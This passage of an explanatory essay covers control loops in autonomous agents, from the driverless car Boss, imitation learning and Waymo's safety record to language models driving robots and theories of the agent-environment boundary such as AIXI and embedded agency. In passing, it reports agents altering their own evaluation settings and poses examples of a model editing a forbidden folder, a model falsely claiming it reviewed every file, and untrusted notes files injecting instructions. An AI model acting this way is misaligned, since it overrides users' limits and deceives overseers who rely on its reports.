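| Maneuver | When to change lanes or enter an intersection | Another car reaches its stop line first |
| Trajectory | The path and speed for the next stretch | A parked car sticks out into the lane |
| Steering and speed | Positions of the wheel, accelerator and brake | The car drifts off the chosen path |

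Each loop's action sets the goal for the loop below it. The route layer chooses a street, the maneuver layer chooses a place in a lane along that street, and the trajectory layer works out how to get there. An outer loop can take longer because the inner ones keep the car on the road in the meantime.

The route layer computed a value for every point in the road network, meaning how quickly the car could reach its next checkpoint from there. If Boss missed a turn, the layer already had the best way onward. In the terms used for Markov decision processes, it had a policy, which gives an action for every state, instead of a plan that stores a single route.

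For normal driving, the trajectory layer selected several points the same distance ahead, some to the left of the lane's center and some to the right. It computed two paths to each point, one smooth and one with a sharper initial turn. It scored the paths by distance from obstacles, smoothness and how closely they followed the lane, and the car drove the best one. These calculations used a model of the car that included the delay between a command and the car's response.

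In parking lots, Boss used an *anytime* planner, which quickly finds a rough plan and improves it for as long as there is time. The planner could also repair a plan when new information arrived. As Boss approached its parking space during one qualifying test, it saw more of a parked car, found that its path no longer worked, and switched to one that looped around first. Boss also started planning its path to the next destination while still parking, so it never had to wait for a plan.

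Some of Boss's delays were deliberate. Its sensors sometimes reported nonexistent obstacles and lost sight of real cars, so the route layer ignored an apparent roadblock until it had lasted about five seconds. A wait that long matters little when choosing streets, though it would be disastrous in the steering loop. Before pulling out into traffic, Boss waited until the gap had looked safe for one second.

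Delay also determined how far Boss had to see. To cross a lane of traffic, it needed a gap at least as long as the time to cross, plus the system's maximum delay, plus a minimum spacing between cars. If those were 4, 0.5 and 1 seconds, the gap would have to be 5.5 seconds. A car approaching at 48 km/h covers 73 meters in that time, so Boss would have to see at least that far, plus a safety margin. Each additional half second of delay would add almost 7 meters.

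### What learned driving models merge

People wrote most of Boss's rules by hand. Many recent systems instead use one large neural network trained to do the work of several layers. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), for example, takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and produces a trajectory. It combines perception, predicting what other road users will do, choosing a maneuver and planning the trajectory. A navigation system can still supply the route, and a conventional controller still follows the trajectory. NVIDIA reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in a test car, during which a car at freeway speed travels about 3 meters. It released an open version of the model in January 2026.

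Merging the layers can prevent mistakes that happen when one layer doesn't pass on information another needs. Boss's tracking system, for instance, passed on only a list of moving objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, so the layers that chose what to do had no information about whether a pedestrian had glanced at the traffic. A single network can learn to use that cue, but engineers can no longer check each layer separately.

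Some driving systems still combine parts that run at different speeds. In December 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a model with two such parts. The fast part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, while a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. Both send their output to the component that generates trajectories.

### Why copying a good driver can fail

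A straightforward way to train such a network is to record people driving and teach it to predict what they did. But good drivers stay near the center of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back to it. When the network makes a small steering error, its camera shows a view slightly unlike anything in the recordings. This makes another error more likely, which leads to an even less familiar view.

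Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the network chooses a different action from the human driver with probability $\epsilon$, measured on the situations the human gets into. Each step of bad driving costs at most 1, and the drive lasts $T$ steps. They proved that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the network's policy and $\pi^*$ is the human's.

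The bound has one factor of $T$ because the network can make its first mistake at any step, and another because that mistake may spoil every later step. In a drive of 1,000 steps, at ten steps per second, with $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a network that always recovered at once would make 0.1 bad steps on average. If it never recovered, the average would be about 48, because it would make a mistake in roughly one drive in ten and lose about half of that drive. The bound is 100. Doubling the length of the drive would double the average for the network that always recovers, but quadruple the bound. In the earlier arithmetic for language model agents, every step had the same risk, whereas here one mistake makes the next more likely.

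The remedy is to train the network on the situations its own driving leads to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell let the learner drive, asked an expert what they would have done at each point, added the answers to the training data, and repeated this. With this method, *DAgger*, the extra error grows roughly in proportion to $T$, provided an expert who took over after a mistake could recover with limited further error. In a racing game, the learner stopped falling off the track after about 15 rounds. Adding more recordings of expert laps hardly helped, because the laps were all alike.

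Letting an untrained network drift across a real road is dangerous, so developers find other ways to show it how to recover. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, trained partly on camera images shifted to look as if the van were off center, each paired with the steering needed to correct this. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) applied a similar method to whole trajectories. Pure imitation had not worked well enough even with about 30 million recorded examples, so *ChauffeurNet* added artificial departures from the recorded path and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Developers can also let the network practice in a simulator.

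### Testing on recordings

The same problem affects testing. An *open-loop* test shows the system a recording of a human driving and compares the system's chosen trajectory with the driver's. The next image is the same whatever the system chose, so its errors can't accumulate. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives a real or simulated car, and its choices affect what it sees next.

The two kinds of test can give opposite rankings. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a benchmark that gives both kinds of score out of 100. A simple learned planner scored 86 on the recordings but 50 when it controlled the car. Another planner, which generated a few candidate trajectories by fixed rules and simulated each before choosing, scored 42 on the recordings and 93 when it controlled the car. The open-loop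 score drops when a planner drives differently from the person in the recording, even if it drives well. For example, a car that sets off a second later than the human may be safe, but it will be several meters away from the recorded position.

High open-loop scores can also come from a shortcut. Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received only the car's recent motion and a command such as "turn left", with no camera images. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, its planning scores were comparable to those of systems with cameras. Cars mostly continue their recent motion, so that motion predicts the next three seconds well. But the network can't detect obstacles, so a car it controlled would drive into any in its path.

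Closed-loop simulation also has weaknesses. The other simulated drivers may only be replaying a recording, so they don't react when the tested car brakes, and a simulator can only test for hazards that someone has put in it.

The gap between answering and acting also appears when models control robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first in text and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates don't carry over to real homes. But the results show that a model's good answer about a situation may reveal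 little about how it would act in that situation.

### How long to keep to a plan

An agent in a changing world also has to decide how often to reconsider what it is doing. This question is central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles what to do and so limits further deliberation. Someone who intends to leave for the airport at noon works out how to get there, turns down lunch at noon, and doesn't reconsider the trip at every traffic light. People have limited time to think, so they would get little done if they kept reconsidering every plan. But someone who never reconsidered would drive to the airport even after the airline canceled the flight.

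David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested the tradeoff in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). Their simulated agents earned points by reaching holes on a grid before the holes disappeared. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time. As the world changed faster, cautious agents could outscore them, because a bold agent kept walking toward holes that no longer existed. Agents that replanned only in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of their target, did better still.

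In a simpler version, each target starts ten moves away, and the agent heads for a new one after reaching the current one or giving up. The table shows how many targets each agent reaches on average in the time needed for 1,000 moves.

| Agent | Targets vanish with 1% chance per move | Targets vanish with 10% chance per move |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 35 |
| Cautious, with each check taking a tenth of a move | 86 | 45 |
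| Cautious, with each check taking as long as a move | 45 | 13 |
| Alerted for free when its target vanishes | 95 | 54 |

When checks are quick, the cautious agent loses slightly in the slow world and wins in the fast one. When each check takes as long as a move, it loses in both, because more targets vanish while it is checking. So frequent reconsideration helps in a fast-changing world only if reconsidering is also fast. The alerted agent does best, but it needs a quick way to detect the events that matter.

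Boss similarly replanned its route whenever it observed a change. It also had to decide how long to keep treating a road as blocked once it could no longer see the blockage. Urmson and colleagues gave each blocked road a penalty that halved at regular intervals, $c = p \cdot 2^{-a/h}$, where $p$ is the initial penalty, $a$ is the time since Boss last saw the blockage and $h$ is the half-life. If the penalty starts at 800 seconds of driving, the half-life is 10 minutes and the detour takes 100 seconds longer than the blocked road, Boss would try the road again after 30 minutes, when the penalty has fallen to 100 seconds. If the blockage were permanent, Boss would waste time checking it repeatedly, so Urmson and colleagues suggest lengthening the half-life after every visit.

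The same choice arises within a single robot movement. Many learned controllers produce a sequence of actions from each observation, a method called *action chunking*. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao and colleagues trained robot arms to copy human demonstrations at 50 actions per second. Averaged over several tasks, the controller succeeded in about 1% of attempts when it chose one action at a time and 44% when it chose 100, or two seconds' worth. Longer sequences did slightly worse.

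Ross and Bagnell's analysis suggests that committing to a sequence of actions helps because a robot that makes a hundredth as many decisions has far fewer chances to drift away from the demonstrations. Sequences also help the robot get past pauses in a demonstration. If a person held still for a moment, a controller that sees only the current image may copy the stillness, see the same image again, and never move. But the robot runs open loop within a sequence, so if a cup slips from its grip, it can't respond until the sequence ends.

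Computing the next sequence takes time too, and a robot that stops to wait for it moves in jerks. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) have the robot compute the next sequence while it carries out the current one. The actions it will perform before the computation finishes stay fixed, and the new sequence has to continue smoothly from them. Their robot could light a match this way despite substantial delays.

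### Boyd's loop

The best-known loop of this kind outside engineering came from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist, divided a pilot's activity into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This *OODA loop* has since spread to business, sport and cybersecurity. Boyd was partly trying to explain why American F-86 pilots had done so well in the Korean War against the MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. He thought the F-86's large canopy gave its pilots a better view and its hydraulic controls let them switch maneuvers faster.

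Boyd advised getting inside the opponent's loop by changing the situation faster than the opponent can respond. If one pilot changes direction every two seconds and the other takes three seconds to respond, each response fits a situation that has already passed. The slower pilot may then do worse by reacting strongly than by barely reacting.

Boyd's own diagram of the loop, in *The Essence of Winning and Losing* (1995), is more complicated than the simple circle that people often draw and read as a lesson about speed. Its largest part is orientation, which combines new information with earlier experience, cultural traditions and inherited traits, and shapes what the pilot notices. Arrows also run from orientation directly to action, for skilled responses that need no explicit decision.

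In the other models' terms, orientation covers both the agent state and the process that updates it. Boyd therefore gave the most weight to a step that the phrase "observe, decide, act" leaves out. But his loop is hard to test because he presented it mainly in briefings and never gave a precise measure of orientation. A pilot who wins may have had the faster loop, the better aircraft or more training.

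### Driverless taxis on real roads

Waymo's taxis provide by far the largest closed-loop test of a driving agent. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The difference is largest at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had an estimated 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 88 and 169. Many of the 88 may have been other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which the car can do little to prevent, and this would explain the smaller gap.

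The human crash rate is partly an estimate. Police never hear about many injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier years may be weak evidence about today's cars.

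The human figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had problems. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

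This was the second pause in Waymo's freeway rides in 2026. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

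These failures seem to be problems of orientation, in Boyd's terms, rather than slow reactions. A car can respond within a tenth of a second to every cone and patrol car around it and still fail to recognize that the road is closed. If it treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, for instance, overtaking them would be reasonable. Crash statistics are also a poor measure of this kind of mistake, because they don't count driving into a closed lane unless the car hits something.

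Remote staff can help when a car encounters a problem, which is why Reimer calls the cars highly automated but not autonomous. Their help adds a slower loop around the ones in the car. This loop works when the car can wait safely for advice, which it often can on a city street but seldom can in a freeway lane.

### Language models controlling robots

Language models have only recently become able to control robots, and their main handicap is that they are slow. In July 2026, Anthropic found that the models' performance depended heavily on how researchers connected them to the robot. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks that involved finding their way and handling objects when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. This division of labor resembles Boss's, with the language model as the slow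 outer loop.

The models improved quickly that autumn. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a robot with two arms. When the model directed the movements from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it chose from a list of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task. Toropov had to adjust the setup for the model's delay, and each attempt cost about $5. These are a company's own tests on one robot. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a broader comparison, ranked language models first and second in November, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It also described robots as "still slow".

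The size of the delay is clearer in RoboColiseum, a simulated test described in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Four leading language models did better than specialized robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than one such system at general handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one set of trials, a task took 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions on average, or about two minutes per decision, enough time for a car at freeway speed to travel 3.5 km.

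The same trials show how much the models relied on feedback. When the researchers stopped reporting how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose to 58 minutes. In a separate test, the model had to put a block into a box in four different layouts. It succeeded in all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with an agent losing part of its state.

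In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot with ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

Whether the simulator pauses while a model computes partly determines how well a score in simulation carries over to a real kitchen. If it pauses, a robot halfway through a step will not fall over, however long the next decision takes. If it keeps running, the model has to finish in time or let a faster loop control the robot. The code that the models keep from practice could provide that loop, because a short program can read a sensor and correct a movement many times before the language model produces its next output.

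## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The code a language model writes to control a robot could count as part of the agent or as a tool in its environment. The definitions of "agent" and "environment" can't determine which, because they apply only after someone has decided which signals are actions and which are observations.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person feeling their way through a dark room with a stick. If they hold it loosely, they feel the stick as an object in their hand, but if they grip it firmly, they feel the furniture at its far end, and the stick works like part of the arm. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a broader argument that whether something is an agent depends on choices such as where to draw the line between it and its environment.

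*The Extended Mind* (1998), by philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that part of a person's memory can be outside the body. Inga wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. He always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote down the address because he accepted it as true. A library book would fail to meet most of these conditions. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a mind can depend on an object without the object being part of it.

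Otto walks to 53rd Street whether his notebook is part of the environment or part of him. If it is part of the environment, opening it is an action and the address is an observation. If it is part of Otto, its pages belong to his agent state, and looking something up is a step in choosing his next action.

### Control as the test

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's control program can choose what voltage to send to a motor, but not how fast the motor turns, which also depends on the load. The motors are therefore part of the environment, as are the robot's cameras and a person's muscles, skeleton and eyes. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so an agent can know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to do its task, as a person can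 with a Rubik's cube.

The rule also puts the reward outside the agent, even if the robot's own hardware computes it, because the reward defines the task. In 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had changed the settings of their own evaluation, which are outside the agent's control in the formal model.

This still leaves several places to put the boundary. Sutton and Barto point out that a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, forces at the tires, or choices of where to go. One machine can also contain several agents. In the driverless car Boss, a lane change was an action for the maneuver layer but part of the situation for the trajectory layer.

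In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. Learning to type may be an example. A beginner chooses each key and checks where the finger lands, but with practice starts choosing words instead.

### The best policy depends on the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary can also change which policy is best. Suppose a machine sees a light that is equally likely to be red or green, and earns a reward of 1 if it presses the button of the same color. Its software first converts the camera image to gray, which makes the two lights look identical.

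| | Conversion belongs to the environment | Conversion belongs to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The same gray image every time | A red or green light |
| Best policy | Either button | The matching button |
| Best average reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the machine earns | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The machine earns 0.5 in both columns because nothing about it has changed. As Jiang notes, the average return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn, since anyone can measure it by running the machine. But 0.5 is the best possible return in the left column and only half of the best possible return in the right.

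Mathematical guarantees can change in the same way. In Jiang's smallest example, a program has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in another, equally common one. The program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both. If the boundary hides the difference between the situations, the prediction is right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. The guarantee falls to −0.5 if the boundary reveals the difference, although the program still averages 0.5. Jiang constructs an alternative analysis whose guarantees are the same wherever one draws the boundary.

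The boundary also matters when one agent learns from another. Suppose the machine first has to choose between two rooms. The light is red 90% of the time in the first room and 50% in the second. An expert who sees colors earns 1 in either room, so it has no reason to prefer one. A machine that sees only gray should go to the first room and always press red, which earns 0.9 on average. If it copies an expert who happens to choose the second room, it earns an average of 0.5.

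This is a simplified version of Jiang's proof that an optimal policy's demonstrations can be useless to a learner that observes less than the policy does. The machine could do badly even if it copied the expert's choice of room perfectly, whereas the driving networks failed because their small errors accumulated.

Game-playing programs can run into this problem when they search by saving and restoring a simulator's entire memory. That memory includes the random-number generator, so the search can find out how random events will turn out. A network trained to imitate the search then copies moves chosen with that knowledge.

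### The model, the harness or the team

For a language model agent, we could draw the line around the model alone, the model with its harness, or a team of models.

| | Model alone | Model with harness | Team of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | The prompt | Tool results and messages from the user | Anything that reaches a member from outside the team |
| Actions | The text it produces | Tool calls that the harness carries out | Tool calls that any member's harness carries out |
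| Memory between model calls | None | The history or a summary of it | Every member's history |
| A notes file | Environment | Environment or agent state | Environment or shared agent state |
| Tools | Environment, like the code that runs them | Environment, but the rules for running them are part of the agent | The same as for a model with its harness |
| Another model on the team | Another agent | Another agent | Part of the agent |

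Suppose the harness's summary of a conversation omits the user's instruction never to touch the billing folder, and the model then edits a file there. If the agent is the model alone, it responded reasonably to a prompt that lacked the instruction, but if the agent includes the harness, it forgot what the user had told it. The user will probably see it as forgetting, since they gave the instruction to the whole product. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model or repair the harness needs to treat the model alone as the agent.

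The harness can also remove information before it reaches the model, as the conversion to gray does. If the error is on line 20 of a long test report and the harness shows the model only the last 100 lines, the model may be doing as well as its prompt allows even though the model and harness together do badly.

Drawing the boundary around a whole team of models can hide where a mistake began. Suppose one model tells another that it has reviewed every file when it has skipped half of them. The second model has received a false observation from another agent, but someone who treats the team as one agent would call it an internal error.

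A notes file that the harness adds to every prompt is much like Otto's notebook, because it is always there and the model doesn't have to look for it. A file that the agent has to find and open is more like the library book. But if other people or programs can edit the notes file, an agent that trusts it as its own memory may follow a stranger's instructions. It's safer to treat the file as part of the environment, whoever wrote the first version.

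Taken literally, Sutton and Barto's rule puts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in the environment, because the agent usually can't change them. It allows the agent's notes to be part of the agent, because the agent can rewrite them however it likes. This is nearly the reverse of how people usually think about it. The rule works well for motors and rewards, but is a poor guide to which part of a system makes the choices.

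### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find the boundary in the system itself, so that nobody has to choose it. Their main proposal is the *Markov blanket*, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s. A set of variables $b$ is a Markov blanket between internal variables $\mu$ and external variables $\eta$ if

$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

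Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside, and vice versa. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

For the thermostat, the temperature reading and the command to the heater can serve as the blanket. The stored bit is internal, and the room is external. Anyone who knows the reading and the command learns nothing more about the room from the bit.

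The neuroscientist Karl Friston divides the blanket into *sensory states*, such as the reading, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, such as the command, through which the inside affects the outside. In *Life as We Know It* (2013) and later work, he argues that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings has a Markov blanket, which for a living cell would include the membrane. He also argues that the thing's internal states will behave as if they were inferring the causes of its sensory states. If he is right, an agent's boundary is a fact about the world.

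Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this argument uses "Markov blanket" in two senses. They use *Pearl blanket* for a feature of a statistical model and *Friston blanket* for what is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They argue that the mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets, and that inferring a Friston blanket requires further philosophical assumptions.

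In a simple model of a house with a thermostat, the outdoor temperature has a Markov blanket too, consisting of the room's temperature and the heater, but nobody would call the weather an agent. The blanket also depends on which variables the model includes. If we add to the model a draft that blows from a window onto the thermometer, the draft becomes part of the outdoor temperature's blanket, although the house hasn't changed.

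Maxwell Ramstead, who has worked with Friston, questioned the distinction between the two kinds of blanket in a reply called *The Empire Strikes Back*. He discussed it in light of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools rather than literal descriptions. An instrumentalist can use Markov blankets without claiming they are real boundaries, but then the blankets can't provide a boundary independent of the modeler.

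Others defend the blanket as a feature of a system's dynamics (which parts influence which over time), not just of a diagram. This makes the blanket less arbitrary. But in 2021 Martin Biehl and two colleagues showed that several published definitions of the blanket are not equivalent, and that parts of Friston's original argument fail without extra assumptions. Friston and his coauthors replied that these points concerned an early version of the theory. Even if the later versions are sound, someone still has to decide which variables to measure and which of the many possible blankets belongs to an agent.

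### Why AIXI can't model itself

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticize the standard model for leaving out how the boundary between agent and environment forms. An animal, for example, starts as a single cell and has to grow the skin that separates it from its surroundings and the nerves that connect it to them. The standard model also leaves out how the world can change or destroy the agent. The clearest example is AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

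At step $k$ of a task that ends at step $m$, AIXI chooses the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The machine $U$ runs the program with AIXI's actions as input and outputs a series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce a given series, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI then averages the total reward over the possible series, assuming it will choose the best available action at every later step.

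AIXI's actions are inputs to every program $q$, so a program can determine what follows from an action, but not which action AIXI chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

Suppose AIXI has ten steps left. Choosing "right" gives a reward of 1 and choosing "left" gives 0. Pressing a button gives 2 but rewires AIXI's computer so that it chooses "left" from then on. If AIXI has learned these rewards, it expects a total of 10 from always choosing "right" and $2 + 9 = 11$ from pressing the button first, because it assumes that it will go on choosing "right" afterward. It therefore presses the button and gets a total of 2.

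Experience may not correct this mistake. If engineers rewired AIXI for a while and then restored it, its history would contain a series of "left" actions that earned no reward, as it would have predicted. Its predictions don't have to account for why it took those actions. For the same reason, critics worry that a robot controlled by something like AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen.

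AIXI can represent part of what the anvil would do. Some of its programs $q$ stop giving rewards after the anvil falls, and it would avoid anvils if the evidence favored those programs. But it can't represent an anvil that stops it from choosing. People believed in immaterial souls for most of history and still kept away from falling objects, partly because injuries hurt. Designers could similarly give a robot negative rewards for minor damage. They could also have it recompute what it would have chosen at each past step and compare this with what it did, which would reveal the rewiring as a discrepancy. These measures might work in practice, but the agent would still treat damage to itself as interference with its actions.

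AIXI also can't model a world that contains an AIXI, because every hypothesis it considers is a computable program and AIXI itself is not computable.

### Four problems for an agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and, like AIXI, is outside his environment. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can think about and improve herself. The paper divides the difficulties of describing an agent like Emmy into four overlapping problems.

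*Decision theory* asks what it means for such an agent to choose. Suppose an agent knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the 5; otherwise, it takes the 10.

If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0", it would take the 5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent would get 5, and the second half would be true because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long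 enough therefore finds the proof and takes the 5.

Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. An agent certain that it will take the 10 assigns zero probability to taking the 5, so calculating what would happen if it took the 5 means dividing by zero. It could sometimes act at random to learn what its other options lead to, but this can mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a security job with an interviewer who can read its program. The interviewer might forgive a rare random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is a good choice, even though it wouldn't get the job if stealing were its policy.

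*Embedded world-models* have to fit inside the world they describe. If an agent is part of the world it models, a complete model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. A model can also change what it describes. If the builders of an unfinished road read each map of its final route and always build a different route, no such map can be accurate.

*Robust delegation* concerns how an agent can trust a successor or its own future self, which will know more than the agent does now. People who visit a new city often plan their route but not every step, and trust themselves to work out the rest. It's hard to say when such trust is justified. An agent that trusts its future self without reason may put off a task forever, because it always expects to do it later.

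*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. If an agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money, the sub-agent may propose plans that make a lot of money but destroy the world. An agent might also create such a part by accident, when it searches for a way to solve a problem and the best solution it finds is a system with its own goal.

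Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that existing theories can't explain how anything inside the world manages to take the $10. People do it without trouble, and Demski and Garrabrant don't predict that intelligent machines will find it difficult.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant later proposed a way to describe agents without choosing a single boundary in advance. In the version by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a frame is a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is something the environment could do, and each cell is the resulting world. Here is a frame for a heater controller in a house where someone else controls the window:

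| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater on** | 22 °C | 16 °C |
| **Heater off** | 18 °C | 10 °C |

The agent can *ensure* a set of outcomes if some row lies entirely inside the set, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside. It *controls* the set if it can do both. This agent controls whether the heater is on, but can neither ensure nor prevent an open window. The highest minimum temperature it can ensure is 16 degrees.

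An agent *observes* a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact, and the table has no separate channel for observations. Suppose we add the rows "on only if the window is open", which leads to 18 or 16 degrees, and "on only if the window is shut", which leads to 22 or 10. The agent now observes whether the window is open, and can keep the temperature between 16 and 18 degrees.

No agent can both observe and control the same fact. If one could, it would be able to make the fact false whenever it was true and true whenever it was false, which is impossible.

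Frames let us compare boundaries precisely because different frames can describe the same four worlds. If we swap the rows and columns, the person at the window becomes the agent, which reflects the symmetry between agent and environment. We could also treat the controller and that person as a single agent with four options, facing an environment with only one option.

However, they don't explain where the rows come from. If the controller runs a fixed program, it will follow only one row, and the others describe what would happen if it did something it won't do. This is the same difficulty as in the choice between $5 and $10.

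### Agents that predict their own actions

Another approach is to have the agent predict its own actions instead of treating them as unexplained inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which predicts actions and observations as a single sequence, so it has to explain its own behavior by the same rules as the rest of the world.

The change has a surprising drawback. Consider an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks toward zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem. The sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so the result doesn't show that it would behave badly. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether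 this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

*Reflective oracles*, which date from 2015, address the problem that AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. With access to such an oracle, an AIXI can consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach. A computable process can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power, so the theory can't describe how an agent copes with being smaller than its world.

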